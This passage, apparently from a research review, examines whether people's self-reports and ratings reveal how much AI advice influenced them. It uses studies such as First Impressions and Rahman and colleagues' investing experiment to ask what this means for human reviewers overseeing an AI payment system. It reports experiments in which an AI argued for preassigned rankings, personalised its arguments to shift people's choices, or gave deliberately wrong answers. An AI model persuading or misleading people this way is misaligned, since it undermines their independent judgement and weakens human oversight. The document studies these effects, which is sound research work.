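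*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason why people find this influence hard to report. It describes people who, when writing with AI, stop drawing ideas from memory and instead evaluate and develop the ideas the AI presents. They may never form the opinions they would have expressed alone, which leaves them nothing to compare the finished text with. A payment reviewer who sees the recommendation from the start is in much the same position.

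### Asking which source helped most

For *First Impressions*, researchers had 278 people consider four products from Amazon. For each product, people read the description first, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. At each stage they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend, on five-point scales. The researchers had rewritten the summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative, and varied the reviews in the same way. They measured the influence of a summary or set of reviews by how far a person's rating moved towards it immediately after they read it.

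After each product, people ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how much each had helped them decide. They strongly preferred the reviews, and one participant said, "I listen to people over AI."

People's rankings of how much the reviews and the AI summary had influenced them matched the changes in their purchase ratings in 67.4% of cases. Most errors understated the AI's influence. In 27.8% of cases, people ranked the reviews higher although the summary had changed their ratings more, and in 4.8% they made the opposite mistake. The results for people's general attitude to the product were nearly the same.

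The published shares don't fit together, however. The researchers report that people ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, and that the summary had the larger influence in about 27% to 28%. But if 4.8% of cases were mistaken rankings in favour of the summary, the other 10.8% must have been correct ones. Adding the 27.8% in which people missed the summary's larger influence gives 38.6%:

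| | Reviews had more influence | AI summary had more influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked reviews higher | 56.6% | 27.8% | 84.4% |
| Ranked AI summary higher | 4.8% | 10.8% | 15.6% |
| Total | 61.4% | 38.6% | 100% |

The figure of 27% to 28% may be the share of missed cases under the wrong label. The discrepancy affects whether 67.4% is a good score. According to the table, somebody who always answered "the reviews" would have been right in 61.4% of cases, so people did slightly better than that. If the summary led in only 27% to 28% of cases, the same fixed answer would have been right about 72% of the time, and people did worse.

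If the table is correct, the rankings contained some information. People put the summary first in 28% of the cases where it had moved their ratings more (10.8 ÷ 38.6), and in 8% of the cases where it hadn't (4.8 ÷ 61.4), so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate were both low. A separate analysis in the same study had a similar result. Sources that people ranked higher had tended to move their ratings more, with correlations of about 0.22 to 0.25, and this was as true of the summaries as of the reviews.

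Ties add to the uncertainty. The summary left purchase ratings unchanged in 48% to 60% of cases, and the reviews left them unchanged in 24% to 45%, depending on whether the two sources agreed. In some cases neither source can have changed the rating, and the researchers do not say how they counted these ties. They also chose this comparison after planning the study and describe it as exploratory.

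People can also find information helpful even if it barely changes their rating. Suppose a payment reviewer reads a recommendation to block a payment and becomes much more suspicious of it. She then opens the account history, finds two similar frauds and is certain. The history may barely change her rating, because the recommendation had already raised it, but she could reasonably call the history more helpful. An evaluator who took her answer as a claim about influence would mark it wrong. The 27.8% may include many answers like hers, so it is an upper estimate of how often people failed to notice the summary's effect.

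### Rating trust and usefulness

*Show me the evidence* found a moderate correlation (0.425) between trust ratings and following advice. This is among the better results for ratings, but the task design may have raised it. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight factual claims with the help of an AI's verdict, and could open the two documents it was based on. In a small think-aloud study beforehand, the first three people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the choice from "True" or "False" to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research".

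The new choice made people consider the AI, but it also made the measured behaviour more similar to the attitude they reported. Someone who presses "Use AI Prediction" is close to saying that she trusts the prediction. A payment reviewer presses "approve" or "block", and she can approve a payment for reasons unrelated to the system, so her trust rating may predict her decisions less well.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* presents the same data and gives a correlation of 0.26 between the trust score and using the AI's explanations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants themselves named the information they had used, so the figure compares one self-report with another. People who think of themselves as trusting the AI may say they used its explanations whether or not they did. The thesis also gives negative correlations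 for individual conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall figure.

Sources can also affect people who don't read them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but *Show me the evidence* points out that participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The links may have worked mainly by showing that the answer came from somewhere credible. A participant who said "I didn't use the sources" could have been truthful about what she read and still have been affected by seeing them listed.

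In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors choose doses for patient cases. The AI's recommendations affected the doses, but adding an explanation made no further difference on average. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

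The missing correlation may be weaker evidence against self-reports than it seems, because if the explanations hardly influenced anybody, there was little variation in influence for the ratings to match. The doctors who called the explanations useful may still have been wrong about the effect on their prescriptions. They may also have meant that the explanations were clear or reassuring, which couldn't be judged from the doses.

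The same team followed this up in 2024 by tracking the eyes of 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. Again, the doctors' ratings of usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. If each of the 19 contributed one pair of figures, a correlation would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Doctors may also look only briefly at an explanation they find useful, and longer at one that confuses them.

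Ratings can also change when behaviour doesn't. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on it. They also cite an experiment on financial advice in which people felt more emotional trust towards the advisor persona that gave worse advice.

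Buçinca and colleagues warned in 2020 that people's ratings of a system may not predict how well they perform with it. In 2021 they tested interfaces that made people think about a case before accepting the AI's answer, and the designs that reduced over-reliance most received the worst ratings. A payment company that let its reviewers vote on a new screen could therefore end up with the one that makes it easiest to copy the AI's answer.

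### When ratings noticed what decisions missed

The experiments by Jones and colleagues also produced results that favour ratings. In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation with the AI assistant, and both their reliance on it and their ratings of it varied with how often it had been right. In the second, 128 students had the same kind of conversations but never learned the correct answers. At the end, they rated from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had said something incorrect.

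| | Assistant had been always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students told the answers: rating of how often it was wrong | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Students not told: rating of how often it was wrong | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Students not told: took its last answer | 90% | 88% | 89% |

When students received no feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to whether they accepted its last answer. But they still rated an assistant that had always been right differently from the other two. An evaluator who looked only at the students' last decisions would have concluded that they had learned nothing about the assistant's quality.

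However, students gave the same average score to an assistant that had been wrong every time as to one that had been wrong half the time. They rated the accurate assistant somewhat more reliable than the others (4.5 compared with 3.9), but that difference could be due to chance.

Students' behaviour was more sensitive to the assistant's accuracy than the last row suggests. The first four conversations covered questions on which students had felt very confident, and the last covered one on which they had felt unsure. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four, students accepted the accurate assistant's answer 83% of the time and the always-wrong assistant's answer 53% of the time. They could evidently resist some bad arguments on subjects they thought they knew. The final rating may have drawn on these earlier conversations, while the last decision depended on a question they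 knew little about.

Jones and colleagues suggest two explanations for the ratings. Students may have been vaguely aware that the assistant was unreliable, but not enough to change what they did. Or they may have looked back at how often they had rejected its answers and concluded that it must often have been wrong. If the second explanation is right, students inferred the rating from their own behaviour, so it adds no information to a log of early disagreements.

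A third experiment, with 420 students, repeated the test with a harder last question, on which each student had been confident and correct. Some students again received no feedback. Among those who had conversations with the assistant, 38% accepted its wrong final answer if it had always been right before, and 48% if it had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. This time the two groups' ratings of how often it was wrong did not reliably differ, but their ratings of how persuasive and how deceptive it was did. The ratings still showed some sensitivity to the assistant's record, but on different scales from before, so an evaluator who had picked one scale in advance might have found an effect in one experiment and none in the other.

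Ratings and reliance agreed better in the fourth experiment, where 263 people discussed questions with either an AI or another participant and then learned the correct answers. Across all conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisors 65%. People also rated the AI more persuasive and more reliable. The experiments therefore suggest that ratings are useful for detecting large differences between advisors, especially when people find out who was right.

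### Asking how much the AI influenced them

Rahman and colleagues asked about influence separately from trust. Their 240 participants, all with experience of investing in shares, ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, a task with no objectively correct answer. They then discussed the companies with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, and ranked the companies again.

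The AI gave all participants the same evidence about the companies when arguing for its assigned ranking. For half of them, it also related its arguments to aspects of their lives, such as their job, household or values.

| | Arguments not personalised | Arguments personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Rating of the AI's influence (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
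| Rating of how right the AI's ranking was (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |

People whose AI had personalised its arguments changed their rankings far more often, and moved further towards the AI's ranking. They also reported being influenced more, but the researchers detected no change in trust, in how right people thought the AI was, or in five other ratings of it. An evaluator who had asked only about trust would have missed the effect.

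Felt influence rose by 0.41 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically spread around the average), while trust in the AI's performance rose by 0.12. With 120 people in each group, the confidence interval for the rise in trust reaches roughly 0.37, so trust may also have increased by an amount the study was too small to detect. The contrast between influence and trust is therefore less sharp than it first appears, though the result still supports asking about influence directly.

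A second comparison gave a similar result. Participants who described themselves as beginner or intermediate investors reported more influence than those who described themselves as advanced or expert (5.14 compared with 4.29). They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% of cases compared with 38.6%), but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

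A third result is less favourable to self-reports. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's tended to move further towards it, with a correlation of 0.40. This is partly because they had more room to move, but if felt influence measured movement, they should also have reported feeling more influence. The correlation between starting distance and felt influence was only 0.12, which could be due to chance. People who started further away also judged the AI's ranking to be less right than others did.

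Felt influence is also a poor guide to how much any one person was influenced. If the ratings in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the personalised group would report more influence than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups' ratings did not differ. With enough reviewers, the payment company could use such ratings to compare two versions of the review screen, but not to identify the reviewers whom the system sways most.

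### Why some answers fared better than others

What people were asked explains part of the pattern. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study could truthfully report that they trusted the AI no more than others did, because personal arguments had changed their rankings without making the AI seem more competent. Their trust ratings were therefore a poor measure of influence. The rankings in *First Impressions* have the same problem, because people were asked about help.

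Krügel and colleagues asked directly about the effect of the advice, so wording can't explain the errors they found. But their participants were at a disadvantage compared with the investors, because they gave only one judgement, after reading the advice. The investors had written down a first ranking, saw it next to the AI's during the conversation, and then entered a second one, so they could answer a question about influence by remembering whether they had changed anything. This fits the suspicion that giving a first answer makes later reports more accurate than they would be on a normal screen.

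But the participants in *First Impressions* also rated each product three times, and they still ranked the AI summary below the reviews in most of the cases where the summary had changed their ratings more. They may have remembered the changes and considered the reviews more helpful anyway, or they may have answered from a general belief that people are a better source than AI. The studies differ in the question participants were asked and the record they had to go on, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

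General beliefs could also explain some of the *correct* answers. The investors easily noticed that the AI was personalising its arguments. They rated how far its advice drew on their own circumstances on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.57 with personalisation and 3.39 without. An investor who believed that personal arguments are persuasive could have inferred that the AI had influenced them more, without detecting any effect on their thinking. An outsider who read the conversation might have guessed the same.

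None of these studies used the observer benchmark, which Morris and colleagues used to show that people knew more about their choices of homes and films than an attentive stranger did. Without that benchmark, Rahman and colleagues' experiment cannot show the same for how much people felt AI advice influenced them, however closely those feelings matched their behaviour. The fixed answer "the reviews" is a very simple substitute for an outsider, and people did either slightly better than it or worse.

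People can also notice an influence without resisting it. The investors whose rankings moved most often were in the group that reported the most influence. In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warnings did not stop the assistant from changing participants' opinions. If a payment reviewer says "I know it affects me", she may well be right, but the evaluator shouldn't assume that she corrects for it.

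Overseers can accurately report what influenced their judgement even when it was a bad reason for that judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that had assessed both the photographs and the technical details. Some people saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. Seeing the assessments made people follow the advice more when the two agreed. But agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed.

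Across all the cars, showing the separate assessments raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. A participant who said "I went with it because both assessments agreed" could have been right about what persuaded her, even though the agreement was no indication of whether the advice was correct.

### How few were professional overseers

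The studies by Krügel, Jones and Rahman and their colleagues, together with *First Impressions* and *Show me the evidence*, analysed answers from about 2,430 people, all of them students or recruited online. None took part as a professional reviewer of AI advice. The investors faced the most familiar kind of decision, but only nine of the 240 called themselves experts, and no money was at risk.

The two studies of intensive-care doctors add 105 professionals, who prescribed for simulated patients. The sepsis experiment had 228 more, but it compared only reports between groups. None of these people were treating their own patients or approving an AI system's work as part of their normal job.

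Real overseers might report more accurately, since they know their work and make the same kind of decision many times. The more experienced investors reported less influence and changed their rankings less often, which is consistent with that. Practice could also make reports worse, because skilled people stop noticing the steps they take. Unlike an anonymous participant rating a dog leash, a payment reviewer also has something to lose by admitting that she copies the system. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters most.
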